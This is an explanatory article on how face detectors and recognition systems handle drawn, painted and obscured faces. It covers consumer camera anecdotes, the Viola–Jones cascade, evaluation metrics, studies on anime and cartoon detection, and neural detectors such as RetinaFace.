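# How face detection and recognition software behaves on drawings, covered faces and faces in shadow

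## What face detection is, and when a drawn face counts as an error

Face detection is the task of finding the faces in an image and marking where they are, without identifying anyone. Face recognition compares a detected face with stored faces to decide whether they show the same person, so an automatic recognition system has to detect a face first. Digital cameras also use detection to set focus and exposure, and photo albums use it as a first step towards grouping pictures by the people in them. Developers train face detectors almost entirely on photographs of people, yet the detectors often detect drawn or painted faces too, and they sometimes miss a real face behind a scarf or half in shadow.

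People often call face detection "recognition" in everyday language. Canon tells users of its Face Detect setting that the camera will "recognize" the subject's face, although the camera only locates the face so that the lens can focus on it. The bloggers in the next few paragraphs also mostly write "recognition," but everything they describe is detection.

### Three people and their cameras

In December 2009 the artist James Gurney was photographing a pencil sketch of a security guard when his camera, a Canon PowerShot SX120, switched itself into portrait mode, as it does when it detects a face. The guard was in profile, and his face was only a few pencil strokes. Gurney's *Face Detection* (2009) describes how he then tried the camera on other pictures. It detected faces in Modigliani's portrait of the painter Soutine and Jawlensky's *Woman with a Forelock*. With Jawlensky's *Medusa*, it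 switched back and forth between automatic and portrait modes. It found no face in Kokoschka's *Loving Couple with a Cat*, or in a picture that Gurney thought it should have detected easily because it matched the cartoonist Scott McCloud's description of the ideal cartoon face. Gurney mentions no trial with a covered face or a face in shadow. Norwood's *Face Detection* (2010), a short blog note from January 2010, quotes Gurney's post and calls the results a mixed bag.

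Jeff Duntemann had made much the same discovery in church a few months earlier. In *Holy Faces*, Duntemann (2009) describes photographing painted Stations of the Cross with a Canon G10, which displays brackets around each face it detects. The paintings are deliberately flat, closer to cartoons than to portraits. In the sixth station, Veronica holds the veil that bears the imprint of Jesus's face, and the camera bracketed both his face and the imprint. The brackets around Veronica flickered, and the camera detected Mary's face only intermittently. At home he aimed the camera at portraits on a computer screen, including the *Mona Lisa* and several Rembrandts, and it detected most of the faces. It did worse on comics. It missed Marlys and Maybonne, two of Lynda Barry's characters, but detected some of their friends. It also missed the casts of two webcomics and every talking animal.

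Duntemann drew some rules of thumb from this. A face needs visible eyes (Marlys always wears opaque glasses), large eyes work better than small ones, the head should be roughly human in shape, and above all the face should be turned towards the camera. Profiles never worked for him, and three-quarter views worked about half the time.

The third test dates from September 2021, when the writer Austin Kleon saw his iPhone marking faces in a graphic book by Kristen Radtke. He went through a comics anthology to see how realistic a drawing had to be for the phone to detect a face. It detected faces drawn by Chris Ware, Adrian Tomine, Daniel Clowes and, to his surprise, Ben Katchor. He also guessed whose faces it would detect in *Love and Rockets*, a series by two brothers, and was wrong. He concluded that more abstract faces are generally less likely to be detected, though there are exceptions.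 One of his readers, for example, makes drawings that look abstract to people but still trigger face detectors.

These tests are anecdotal. Three people each tried one device on whatever pictures they had, and none of them recorded what share of the faces shown to the camera it detected. The size of the face in the frame, the angle and the room light all varied along with the style of drawing, so nobody can tell which of these determined a given result. The results also conflict, since Gurney's camera responded to a profile in pencil and Duntemann's never responded to a profile. The tests do show that ordinary consumer detectors detect some drawn faces and miss others, and that which ones they detect does not follow human judgement of what is obviously a face.

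The only clue they offer about covered faces is Marlys, a cartoon girl who wears glasses. Her case is consistent with Nikon's manual, which warns under the heading *Face Detection* that the camera may fail to find faces partly hidden by sunglasses or other obstructions. But one cartoon is weak evidence, and her drawing style alone may have caused the failure.

### From a picture to a decision

According to lecture notes titled *Face Recognition and Related Problems*, a face recognition system first finds a face in the picture, then matches it to an item in a database. In a modern system, the matching takes several steps.

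1. Detection. The detector examines regions of the image at many positions and sizes and gives each one a confidence score, a number that expresses how face-like the region is. It reports the regions that score above a set threshold. Each report takes the form of a bounding box, a rectangle around the supposed face.
2. Alignment. A second model, or a second output of the same one, locates the eyes and the mouth inside the box. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points land on standard positions, so that every face arrives at the next step upright and at the same size.
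3. Embedding. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Training has adjusted the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.
4. Comparison. The system measures how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$, which comes to 1 when they point the same way.
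5. Decision. If the similarity exceeds a second threshold, the system declares a match.

People often confuse the detection threshold, which determines whether a region counts as a face, with the recognition threshold, a separate setting that determines whether two faces count as the same person's.

Missed faces and false detections affect the later steps differently. If the detector misses a face, the software computes no embedding, makes no comparison, and leaves no sign in the output that anyone was there. Someone searching an archive for a friend will not learn that the software skipped the friend's picture. If the detector instead accepts a region with no face, such as a cushion, the later steps still run. The alignment model picks out the most likely eye positions on the cushion, and the embedding network produces its usual 512 numbers, because it has no output that means "this is not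 a face". Those numbers will be closer to one stored person's than to any other's. Whether a false match follows depends entirely on the second threshold.

Alignment errors are harder to notice. Suppose the detector finds a real face but the alignment step marks an eyebrow as an eye. The software tilts and stretches the face to fit, which changes the embedding and lowers its similarity to a good photograph of the same person, perhaps below the threshold. The system then rejects a true match, and the recognition model appears to have failed. If the misaligned image is the one on file, the error affects every later comparison.

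### How testers count errors

Testers score a detector on pictures where people have already drawn the correct box around each face. They compare each reported box with the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union, runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that coincide. Under a common rule, a detection counts as correct if the ratio is 0.5 or above. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the reported box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 7,500 square pixels and cover 12,500 in total. The ratio is 0.6, so the detection counts. If the reported box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the ratio falls to 6,000 over 14,000, or about 0.43, and the tester records two errors, a false positive for the misplaced box and a miss for the face it should have enclosed.

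A false positive is a region that the detector reports as a face but should not, given the system's purpose. A miss is a face that it should have reported but did not. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Computer Face Recognition*, an introductory web page, describes the same tradeoff in the oldest kind of detector, which relied on hand-written rules that rejected some faces if they were too detailed and accepted other things as faces if they were too loose.

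In an invented example, a face detector processes a snapshot of five people in a living room. It scores their faces 0.98, 0.93, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.34. It also scores a cartoon face on a poster at 0.74, a wall socket at 0.45 and a cushion at 0.22. Suppose for now that the user wants to detect only the faces of the people in the room.

| Threshold | People found | Misses | False positives | Share of reports that are correct |
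|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 (poster) | 75% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 2 (poster, socket) | 67% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 3 (poster, socket, cushion) | 63% |

No threshold picks out only the five people, because the poster scores higher than two of them. In the camera tests, a score that moves above and below the threshold from frame to frame would produce the kind of flicker Duntemann saw around Veronica and make Gurney's camera flip between modes at the *Medusa*. Neither man could see the scores, so this is an inference, though the obvious one.

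The last column of the table is the detector's precision. Recall is the share of true faces that the detector finds, and it rises from 40% to 100% down the same rows. Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. In its simplest form, the tester ranks all the reports by score, goes down the list, notes the precision at each true face, and takes the mean. In the living room those precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, which gives an AP of about 90%. A detector that ranked every person above every other object would reach 100%. AP has the merit of not depending on the choice of threshold, but this also makes it a weaker guide to a product, which runs at one threshold that its maker chose and the user usually cannot see.

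Recognition is measured differently from detection because it compares pairs of faces. Petersen (2008), in the course slides *Faces*, describes the aim as few false accepts and false rejects, and as many true accepts and true rejects as possible. Testers usually set the match threshold so that the system wrongly accepts only a small, stated share of different-person pairs, say 0.1%, then measure the share of same-person pairs it accepts. The result is the true accept rate at a given false accept rate, or TAR at FAR. With 10,000 different-person pairs and a FAR of 0.1%, the system wrongly accepts ten. If it accepts 1,900 of 2,000 same-person pairs at the same threshold, the TAR is 95%.

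The stated FAR matters as much as the TAR. A FAR of 0.1% is tolerable when one person unlocks one phone, but when an investigator compares one photograph with 10,000 stored faces, the same rate produces about ten false matches on average. Neither AP nor TAR can be inferred from the other, because a detector may find every face in a comic book while the recognition model used with it cannot tell any two of the characters apart.

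### A depicted face and a present one

In the living-room example, the poster counted as an error only because the user wanted to find the people in the room. If the user instead ran a comics archive and wanted every face, drawn or photographed, the poster would count as a sixth true face. The AP would rise from about 90% to about 98%, even though the detector and its eight scores were unchanged. No experiment on the software could settle which figure is right, because that depends on what the user wants the software for.

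Detecting a painted face is rarely an error in a camera. Fujifilm describes face detection as a way to set focus and exposure for portrait subjects, and a photographer who points a lens at a painting probably wants the painted face in focus. Museums have stronger reasons to want painted faces detected. *pareidolia and computer vision* (2014), a blog post, describes running OpenCV, a free library of vision software, on the Tate's published scans of its collection. The blogger was surprised by how well it found faces across a wide variety of art styles, though it also marked a window pane as a face. Anyone indexing the collection would count the painted faces as successes and the window pane as a false positive, but the software reported both in the same way. The post shows only what the software detected, so readers can't tell how many painted faces it missed. Art historians have also wanted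 to identify the people in paintings. *Who's in the picture?* (Sharpe, 2012) reports on a team at the University of California, Riverside, with a $25,000 grant to try face recognition on portraits of unknown sitters. Face recognition starts with detection, so the project needed a detector that accepted painted faces.

In photo album software, whether a detection counts as an error can depend on what was detected. Garfinkel and Rosenberg (2009), in *Detecting Faces in Apple iPhoto '09*, noted that the software sometimes mistook another element of a picture for someone's face. Most people would call that a fault if the element was a lampshade, but they might be pleased if it was a framed portrait of their grandmother. Identity checks are stricter. A bank that opens accounts by selfie needs to reject any drawing, however well drawn, as well as printed photographs and faces on tablet screens.

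A detector has no means of telling a real face from a picture of one. *Computer Face Recognition* describes detection as a two-class problem, face or no face, and developers have generally trained detectors on that question, with no third label for pictures of faces. Some training images contain posters and printed T-shirts, and whoever labels those images must decide whether to box the printed faces. A detector may therefore become slightly more or less likely to detect such faces, but this falls far short of teaching it to distinguish them from real ones.

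Training a detector to refuse drawings would not enable it to tell a depicted face from a real one either. Depiction style, the way an image renders its subject, does not determine whether a person is in front of the camera. A colour photograph of a face, held up to the lens, is as much a depiction as a cartoon is, and it looks far more like the training data. Duntemann described the camera as finding Jesus twice in the sixth station, once in person and once on the veil. That is true within the painting's story, but both faces were paint on a church wall. Systems that must tell the difference add a liveness check, a separate test of whether a live person is in front of the camera.

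## How older detectors read light and dark, and why some drawings pass

In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector fast enough to run on live video. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it became the algorithm inside the digital cameras of the 2000s. Neural networks have since overtaken it. But because the Viola–Jones detector uses only sums, subtractions and thresholds, a reader can work out by hand why it accepts one drawing and rejects another, which nobody can do with a neural detector.

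### The Viola–Jones detector

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector trained on greyscale windows of 24 by 24 pixels. The detector slides a window across the picture and tests each position, then makes the window 1.25 times larger and starts again, until the window is about as large as the picture. On the 130 pictures of the paper's main test, this came to 75,081,800 windows, or nearly 580,000 per picture, and hardly any of them held a face. The detector therefore had to reject windows with very little computation and very rarely accept one that had no face.

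Each test measures a rectangle feature, also known as a Haar-like feature. The simplest kind adds up the brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and subtracts the total for a neighbouring rectangle of the same size. A second kind compares a central strip with the strips on either side of it, and a third compares diagonal pairs of rectangles. Because a feature can sit anywhere in the window and have almost any size, there are about 160,000 possible features, according to *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), the longer journal version of the 2001 paper. The 2001 paper gives 180,000. The features record which areas are darker than others. They ignore colour and respond only coarsely to edges and bars.

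Adding up thousands of pixels for every feature would be slow, so the software first builds a table called the integral image. Its entry at each point is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left:

$$ii(x,y) = \sum_{x' \le x,\; y' \le y} i(x',y')$$

where $i$ is the original image. One pass over the picture fills the table. After that, the sum inside any rectangle takes four look-ups, one per corner: the bottom-right entry, minus the top-right, minus the bottom-left, plus the top-left, which the two subtractions have removed twice. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels would otherwise need 5,000 additions. The cost is the same at every size, so the detector can enlarge its features instead of shrinking the picture.

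Viola and Jones used a learning procedure called boosting to choose features. They collected 4,916 faces from a random crawl of the web, labelled them by hand, and added windows from pictures without faces. In each round, the procedure finds the threshold at which each feature best separates faces from non-faces, then keeps the best feature. It then reduces the weight of the examples that feature classified correctly, so the next round concentrates on the mistakes. A feature with weighted error $\varepsilon$ gets a vote of $\alpha = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ in the final decision. The early features had error rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and the later ones between 0.4 and 0.5. An error of 0.2 gives a vote of 1.39 and an error of 0.45 gives 0.20, so the first few features count far more than the later ones.

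The first two are easy to interpret. One compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. The other compares the two eye regions with the bridge of the nose between them, which is usually lighter.

Running every feature on every window would take too long, so Viola and Jones arranged the features in a cascade of 38 stages. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails a stage. The first stage of the 2004 version has two features and rejects about half of the non-faces while keeping nearly all the faces. The second has ten features. The whole cascade has 6,060, but the detector checks an average of only eight per window. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted, so the later stages have a harder task.

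If stage $i$ passes a share $d_i$ of the faces that reach it and a share $f_i$ of the non-faces, the full cascade has a detection rate $D$ and a false positive rate $F$ of

$$D = \prod_i d_i \qquad\qquad F = \prod_i f_i$$

Viola and Jones give the example of a cascade of ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of non-faces. The full cascade passes about 90% of the faces and only six in a million of the non-faces. The same multiplication lowers the pass rate for drawings. Suppose each stage passed 90% of line drawings, to take an invented figure. Only 35% would pass all ten, although the pass rate at each stage would be just nine percentage points lower than for photographs.

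The last ingredient is a correction for lighting. A face in dim light has the same pattern as a face in bright light, but all its contrasts are smaller. The detector therefore divides each feature value by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the brightness inside the window, a measure of how widely the pixels spread around their mean $m$. It gets this quickly from $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum x^2 - m^2$, where $N$ is the number of pixels and $x$ runs over their values. (The 2004 paper prints the right-hand side with its signs reversed.)

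Training on upright, frontal faces also limits the detector. Viola and Jones observed informally that it worked on heads tilted up to about 15 degrees or turned up to about 45 degrees, and became unreliable beyond that. This fits Duntemann's trouble with profiles but not Gurney's camera, which responded to one. Neither man identifies the software in his Canon, and camera makers could add detectors for other angles.

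### A photograph and a drawing under the same test

The following example uses invented numbers and only the first feature, which compares the eye band with the cheek band. It uses average brightness instead of sums, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Both line drawings are black ink on white paper, with no ink on the cheeks and 10% of the whole window covered in ink.

| Picture | Eye band | Cheek band | Difference | Standard deviation | Normalised difference |
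|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 60 | 140 | 80 | 45 | 1.78 |
| Shaded illustration | 110 | 190 | 80 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Line drawing, 15% ink in the eye band | 217 | 255 | 38 | 77 | 0.50 |
| Line drawing, 10% ink in the eye band | 230 | 255 | 26 | 77 | 0.33 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the first line drawing passes and the second fails. The two differ only by slightly thicker eyelashes or a heavier eyebrow. A difference this small could explain why Duntemann's camera accepted only some of Lynda Barry's characters.

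Line drawings score low because the difference in brightness between the eye band and the cheeks is small, and the detector divides it by a large standard deviation. The difference is small because most of the eye band is still bare paper, so its average stays close to that of the cheeks. The standard deviation is large because the few pixels of ink contrast as strongly as possible with the paper. If an illustrator shades the eye sockets in grey, the whole band darkens and the drawing passes by a wide margin. It can then score somewhat worse on later features and still pass, while the unshaded line drawing has almost no margin at any stage.

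The blackness of the ink, on the other hand, makes no difference. Let the paper have brightness $P$ and the ink $K$, and let ink cover a share $e$ of the eye band, $c$ of the cheek band and $q$ of the whole window. The normalised difference is

$$\frac{(P-K)(e-c)}{(P-K)\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{e-c}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

and the contrast between ink and paper cancels out. A pale pencil sketch gets the same value as the same sketch in black ink, at least until the pencil is so faint that the grain of the paper matters.

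The result depends on where the ink lies. If the artist of the first line drawing fills in the hair, so that ink covers 25% of the window instead of 10%, the value drops from 0.50 to 0.35 and the drawing fails, even though the eyes haven't changed. If the artist instead erases stray lines until ink covers only 5% of the window, the value rises to 0.69. So a sparse drawing can do well on this feature if most of its ink is around the eyes. The typical outline drawing does badly because its lines also run along the jaw, hair and collar. Sunglasses and cast shadows change the same quantities, as explained in later sections.

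The first feature also responds to things that aren't faces. If the upper half of a detection window is evenly dark and the lower half evenly light, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two, so the normalised difference is 2, higher than for the photographed face. A shelf against a wall can produce this pattern. The second feature rejects the shelf because it requires two dark areas with a lighter strip between them, but a sash window has these, with a dark pane on each side of a pale glazing bar and a pale sill below. Most such areas presumably fail a later stage, but with half a million positions and sizes to test in each picture, a few will happen to pass every stage.

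### Edges instead of areas

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) became the other common hand-designed method. The software measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It divides the window into small square cells, often 8 pixels wide, and adds up the edge strength in each cell for each of about nine directions. It then scales these totals by the strength of the edges in neighbouring cells, which again removes much of the effect of lighting, and a classifier compares a weighted sum of all the totals with a threshold. An inked jawline and the edge of a photographed jaw run in the same direction at the same place in the window, so they add to the same totals. Many versions treat a change from light to dark like a change from dark to light, so both sides of a pen stroke also add to the same total. A clean outline should therefore be less of a handicap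 than with rectangle features. Exaggerated proportions still cause trouble because they move edges into the wrong cells.

### Tests on drawn faces

Early face detection tests included drawn faces. The benchmark that Viola and Jones used, a collection from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, has 507 labelled faces in 130 pictures, five of which contain line-drawn faces. Another research team removed those five pictures before reporting its result, which left 483 faces. Viola and Jones kept them, so any drawing their detector missed counted as an error. They presumed that the other team would have scored lower on the full set, which suggests that they expected drawings to be harder to detect. Viola and Jones don't report how many of the 24 faces in those pictures their detector found, and the number can't be worked out from the overall result. At its second most permissive setting, the detector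 found 93.9% of all the faces, and the 31 or so it missed could include all 24 or none of them.

In 2014, Terence Eden ran OpenCV over the Tate's collection, as described in *pareidolia and computer vision*. The library's standard face detector at the time was a Viola–Jones cascade. Eden doesn't name the detector he used, but his results, including a window pane accepted as a face, are consistent with a cascade. Many painters model faces in light and shade, and a cascade should accept such faces easily.

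In the same year, Chau, a student at Stanford, supplied the counts that Eden's post lacks in *Face Detection and Recognition of Drawn Characters*. Chau took 1,000 anime-style pictures from an online image board, all tagged by volunteers as showing a single character, and ran two detectors on them. OpenCV's cascade, trained on photographs of people, got 17.5% of the faces right, with a false positive rate of 2.06%. AnimeFace, which used a similar algorithm but was trained on about 70,000 drawn faces, got 53.6% right, with a false positive rate of 3.10%.

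Images tagged as having a single character don't always show the face from the front, so some of OpenCV's misses must come from pose rather than style. But AnimeFace found three times as many faces with the same range of poses. Chau attributed OpenCV's poor result to the lack of contrast between eyes and cheeks in flatly coloured drawings, and reported that such detectors do reasonably well on characters with realistic shading. That agrees with the worked example, but Chau gave no figures for the shaded characters.

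Chau then trained a new cascade on just 650 drawings and 200 pictures of scenery. On a second set of 1,000 pictures, it got 51.7% right with 16.3% false positives, while AnimeFace got 61.6% right with 5.00% false positives. Rectangle features can therefore detect a good share of anime faces when the thresholds are learned from anime, and much of the trouble with OpenCV's detector came from training it on photographs. The cascades trained on drawings still missed four or five faces in ten, so better training data didn't solve the whole problem.

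A later comparison, *Bringing Cartoons to Life* (Jha, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2018), tested three detectors on 500 pictures from a collection of cartoons and caricatures of 100 public figures. The detectors were a Haar cascade, a HOG detector from the free library dlib, and MTCNN, an early neural detector. The paper reports how often each one found only the face, found the face and also a wrong region, or missed the face.

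| Detector | Face only | Face and a wrong region | Face missed | Face missed, frontal faces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 78.2% | 12.8% | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| HOG | 70.5% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Haar cascade | 57.2% | 8.4% | 34.4% | 27.5% |

The HOG detector missed about a third as many faces as the cascade, which would be expected if outlines preserve edges better than they preserve areas of light and dark. But it marked wrong regions about twice as often. On frontal faces, it missed slightly fewer than the neural network.

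Jha and colleagues trained the cascade in the last row themselves rather than using one trained on photographs. Their positive examples were all cartoons, and their negative ones were pictures of fish, flowers, utensils and drinks. MTCNN learned from photographs of people and still did far better, so the weak point here was the cascade method itself or the way the team trained it. Comparing the 57% with Chau's 17.5% doesn't show that caricatures are easier than anime, because both the training and the pictures were different.

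### What the false positives look like

In a typical example, *Introduction to Computer Vision* runs OpenCV's ready-made cascade on a photograph of the Apollo 11 crew and detects the faces of Armstrong, Collins and Aldrin, plus a patch of fabric on Aldrin's sleeve. An engineer can suppress such errors with a setting called minNeighbors, which specifies how many overlapping detections a region needs before the software reports it. A real face usually produces a cluster of them because the detector tolerates small shifts in position and size. Raising the number removes more false detections, but also more faces that only just passed. Drawn faces are likely to be among the first lost because they pass by thin margins.

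Viola and Jones measured the same trade-off on their 130 test pictures. With a strict threshold, the detector found 76.1% of the faces and produced 10 false positives. With a looser threshold, it found 93.9% but produced 167 false positives, more than one per picture. That is still only about two wrongly accepted windows per million.

Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Fake Faces*, ran a Viola–Jones face detector over two big image collections. They then used a second program, which labels every pixel by the kind of thing it shows, to discard any detection that contained part of a person. This left 26,006 false positives, most of which look nothing like a face to humans.

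The team then trained a neural network to separate these false positives from ordinary objects, without showing it any real faces. In a test on photographs of celebrities, it put 99.7% of the real faces in the same class as the false positives, and 99.1% of everything it put there was a real face. Natsume and colleagues concluded that the false positives share properties with real faces that people don't notice. They also trained an image generator on the false positives, and its output had rough eyes, a mouth and the outline of a head. This is to be expected, because every patch a cascade accepts has passed the same long series of light-and-dark comparisons.

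The classification result is probably less striking than it seems. The non-face examples came from a different image collection, were cropped differently, and included only crops that the Viola–Jones detector had rejected. A network could do well partly by learning what those crops have in common and assigning everything else, including real faces, to the other class. The generator's output doesn't have this weakness, because the generator learned only from the false positives.

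The same detector accepted 1.06% of 1,313 objects in which people do see a face, such as a socket with two holes and a slot. That is about 14 objects. It accepted 0.84% of 1,313 pictures with no face and 87.4% of real faces. A later section discusses this kind of resemblance.

The evidence about false positives on art conflicts. OpenCV's cascade made few of them on Chau's anime pictures, and the Haar cascade made the fewest in the comparison by Jha and colleagues. But in *Speaking images*, Bernasconi and Marfia (2025) tried several detectors on nine artworks, looking for one to use in a program that animates painted faces, and found that OpenCV reported a significant number of faces where there were none. They got the best results from DeepFace, a free software package, with MTCNN as its detector. Nine pictures are weak evidence, and the paper doesn't specify which of OpenCV's detectors they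 ran or with what settings. A low minNeighbors value alone could account for the difference. Paintings may also produce more false positives than anime because folds of drapery and dark foliage have light-and-dark structure that flat colour lacks.

### Where these detectors are still used

The Haar cascade is still used in projects that need something small, free and quick to install. *Multi-face emotion detection for effective Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot interface that uses one to find faces and reads the expressions of several people at once. Antipona, Magsino and colleagues (2024) extended the cascade for a security gate in *An Enhancement of Haar Cascade Algorithm Applied to Face Recognition*. In their tests, the unmodified cascade had a recall of 98.6% but a precision of 44%, and their additions, which included a filter against non-faces, raised the precision to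 64%. They were trying to improve both detection and matching, so it is unclear from the figures how many of the errors came from the cascade.

OpenCV 4.13 still includes the cascade and the HOG detector in its main object-detection module. Version 5 moves the cascade to a separate module of extras, which programmers have to add themselves, according to OpenCV's *Cascade Classifier for Object Detection*.

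## How neural detectors handle cartoons, comics and paintings

The Viola–Jones cascade selects from ready-made rectangle features, while a neural detector learns its own features from labelled photographs and combines them through millions of weights. Even so, following a picture through the detector step by step explains a good deal about which drawings it detects as faces.

### From pixels to a face score

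*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural detector of the same name that finds all the faces in a picture in a single pass. It begins with a stack of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. Depending on the weights, the total may be high wherever there is a slanting edge, or wherever a dark spot lies on a lighter background. The totals for one grid form a feature map, which records where its pattern occurs. The next layer does the same with the feature maps instead of the pixels, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Much later layers can respond to something as large as an eye under an eyebrow.

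Deeper feature maps cover the picture more coarsely. RetinaFace uses maps of five sizes, the finest for small faces and the coarsest for large ones. It also adds enlarged copies of the deeper maps to the finer ones, so that these carry some information about larger patterns too. At every point of every map it places three square candidate boxes, called anchors. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels gets the following boxes:

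| Feature map | Distance between points | Sides of the three boxes | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 by 160 | 4 pixels | 16, 20 and 25 pixels | 76,800 |
| 80 by 80 | 8 pixels | 32, 40 and 51 pixels | 19,200 |
| 40 by 40 | 16 pixels | 64, 81 and 102 pixels | 4,800 |
| 20 by 20 | 32 pixels | 128, 161 and 203 pixels | 1,200 |
| 10 by 10 | 64 pixels | 256, 323 and 406 pixels | 300 |

The network uses 102,300 boxes, three quarters of them for tiny faces. For each box, it calculates a face score, corrections that shift and reshape the box, and the positions of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

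A detector usually produces many overlapping, high-scoring boxes for a single face. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Deng and colleagues used a variant called box voting, which merges overlapping boxes instead of deleting all but one.

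During training, the software compares the anchors with boxes that people have drawn around the faces. An anchor counts as a face if its intersection over union with a labelled face is above 0.5, and as background if the value is below 0.3. The software ignores anchors in between. More than 99% of the anchors are background, so each training step uses only the background anchors that the network gets most wrong, at least three for every face anchor. Training changes the network's weights to make the correct label, face or background, more probable.

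### What the training photographs contain

RetinaFace was trained on WIDER FACE, a collection that *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) calls the de facto benchmark for face detection. To build it, Yang, Luo and colleagues used search engines to gather pictures of many kinds of event, then looked through the results and removed near-duplicates and pictures without a human face (*WIDER FACE*, 2015). The collection covers 60 kinds of event and has 32,203 pictures with 393,703 labelled faces. About 40% of the pictures are for training, and these contain 158,989 faces, according to *FA-RPN* (2018), a paper on another detector.

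Half of these faces are only 10 to 50 pixels high, and 7% are higher than 300 pixels. When Deng and colleagues marked eyes, noses and mouths in the training and validation pictures, they found 94,095 faces, nearly half, on which nobody could place the marks. These were so blurred that a person could tell they were faces only from their surroundings.

The backgrounds in the training pictures matter as much as the faces. Yang and colleagues removed the pictures without people, so the background boxes show whatever surrounds people at public events. These boxes rarely contain speech balloons, hatching, lettering or brushwork, so the network gets little training in rejecting such features.

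Detectors have become much better at finding faces in these photographs. In 2015, none of the four detectors that Yang and colleagues tested reached an AP of 30% on the hardest part of the collection. Four years later, RetinaFace reached 91.4%. Both figures come from photographs, so they don't measure how well detectors handle drawings.

### Why a drawing can score high

Training places photographed faces and photographed backgrounds on opposite sides of a boundary, and the boundary continues far beyond the region where the training pictures lie. A drawing is neither a photographed face nor a photographed background, but it still falls on one side or the other. In its last step, the network turns two totals, $z_f$ for face and $z_b$ for background, into a score:

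$$p = \frac{e^{z_f}}{e^{z_f}+e^{z_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_f-z_b)}}$$

The detector gives "face" a score of $p$ and "background" a score of $1-p$. It has no third output for a picture that resembles neither.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the difference $z = z_f - z_b$ depends on only two features. The first, $a$, measures how strongly a region shows two eyes above a mouth, and the second, $t$, measures how much its surface resembles skin. Suppose also that training produced $z = 6a + 2t - 4$.

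| Region | $a$ | $t$ | $z$ | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed face | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Photographed wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| Oil portrait | 0.85 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Cartoon face with huge eyes | 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Sparse pencil sketch | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Abstract pattern with enormous "eyes" | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.9997 |

The cartoon has no skin texture but scores slightly higher than the photograph, because its eyes and mouth are more prominent than any real ones. The abstract pattern is the least like the training pictures but scores highest, because the score depends on how far a region lies on the face side of the boundary, not on how close it is to the training pictures. A real network has hundreds of features at this point, most with no obvious meaning, so the example shows only how such a result can happen.

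Domain shift is a difference in kind between the images a model was trained on and the images it later processes. A face score doesn't indicate whether this shift is present. Tests on photographs may show that regions scoring around 0.96 are faces 96 times out of 100. On manga pages, regions with the same score could be faces much more or much less often, and engineers could find out only by labelling some manga pages. Raising the threshold doesn't reliably filter out drawings. In the example, a threshold of 0.955 would remove the photographed face and keep the cartoon. The same problems arise with sockets and other objects that happen to resemble faces, which the next section covers.

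### Why a drawing can score low

The pencil sketch in the table fails because it has no skin texture and only a weak arrangement of eyes and mouth. Flat colour has a similar effect, because some of a network's filters respond to the gradual change from light to dark across a cheek or down the side of a nose, and their output is close to zero on an evenly pink cheek. Changed proportions weaken the response of the later layers. If an eye takes up a third of the face and the nose is a single tick, a feature that combines eyes, nose and mouth in their usual places receives only part of its usual input.

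Missing skin texture probably hinders detection less for small faces than for large ones, because so many of the small training faces in WIDER FACE are blurred. Shrinking a picture might therefore raise a detector's score for a flatly coloured character. This is a guess, since none of the tests described below varied the size of a drawing on its own.

Research on object recognition suggested that neural networks rely on texture more than most people had expected. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on photographs mostly named the texture. The team also trained a network on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, and it relied much more on shape. Later work confirmed that convolutional networks' preference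 for texture depends heavily on their training. Blurring and recolouring the training photographs, for example, also makes a network rely more on shape. These experiments concerned animals and household objects, so they don't establish how much a face detector depends on skin texture.

In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) tested more directly how much of a network carries over from photographs to art. They took networks trained on photographs, froze the first few convolutional layers, and retrained the rest on pictures of people in various styles. Freezing the first three or four layers made little difference, but accuracy fell rapidly when they froze five or more. This fits how such networks work, since early layers respond to edges and simple patterns, which pen lines and brushstrokes also produce, while later layers respond to the particular forms those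 edges and patterns take in photographs.

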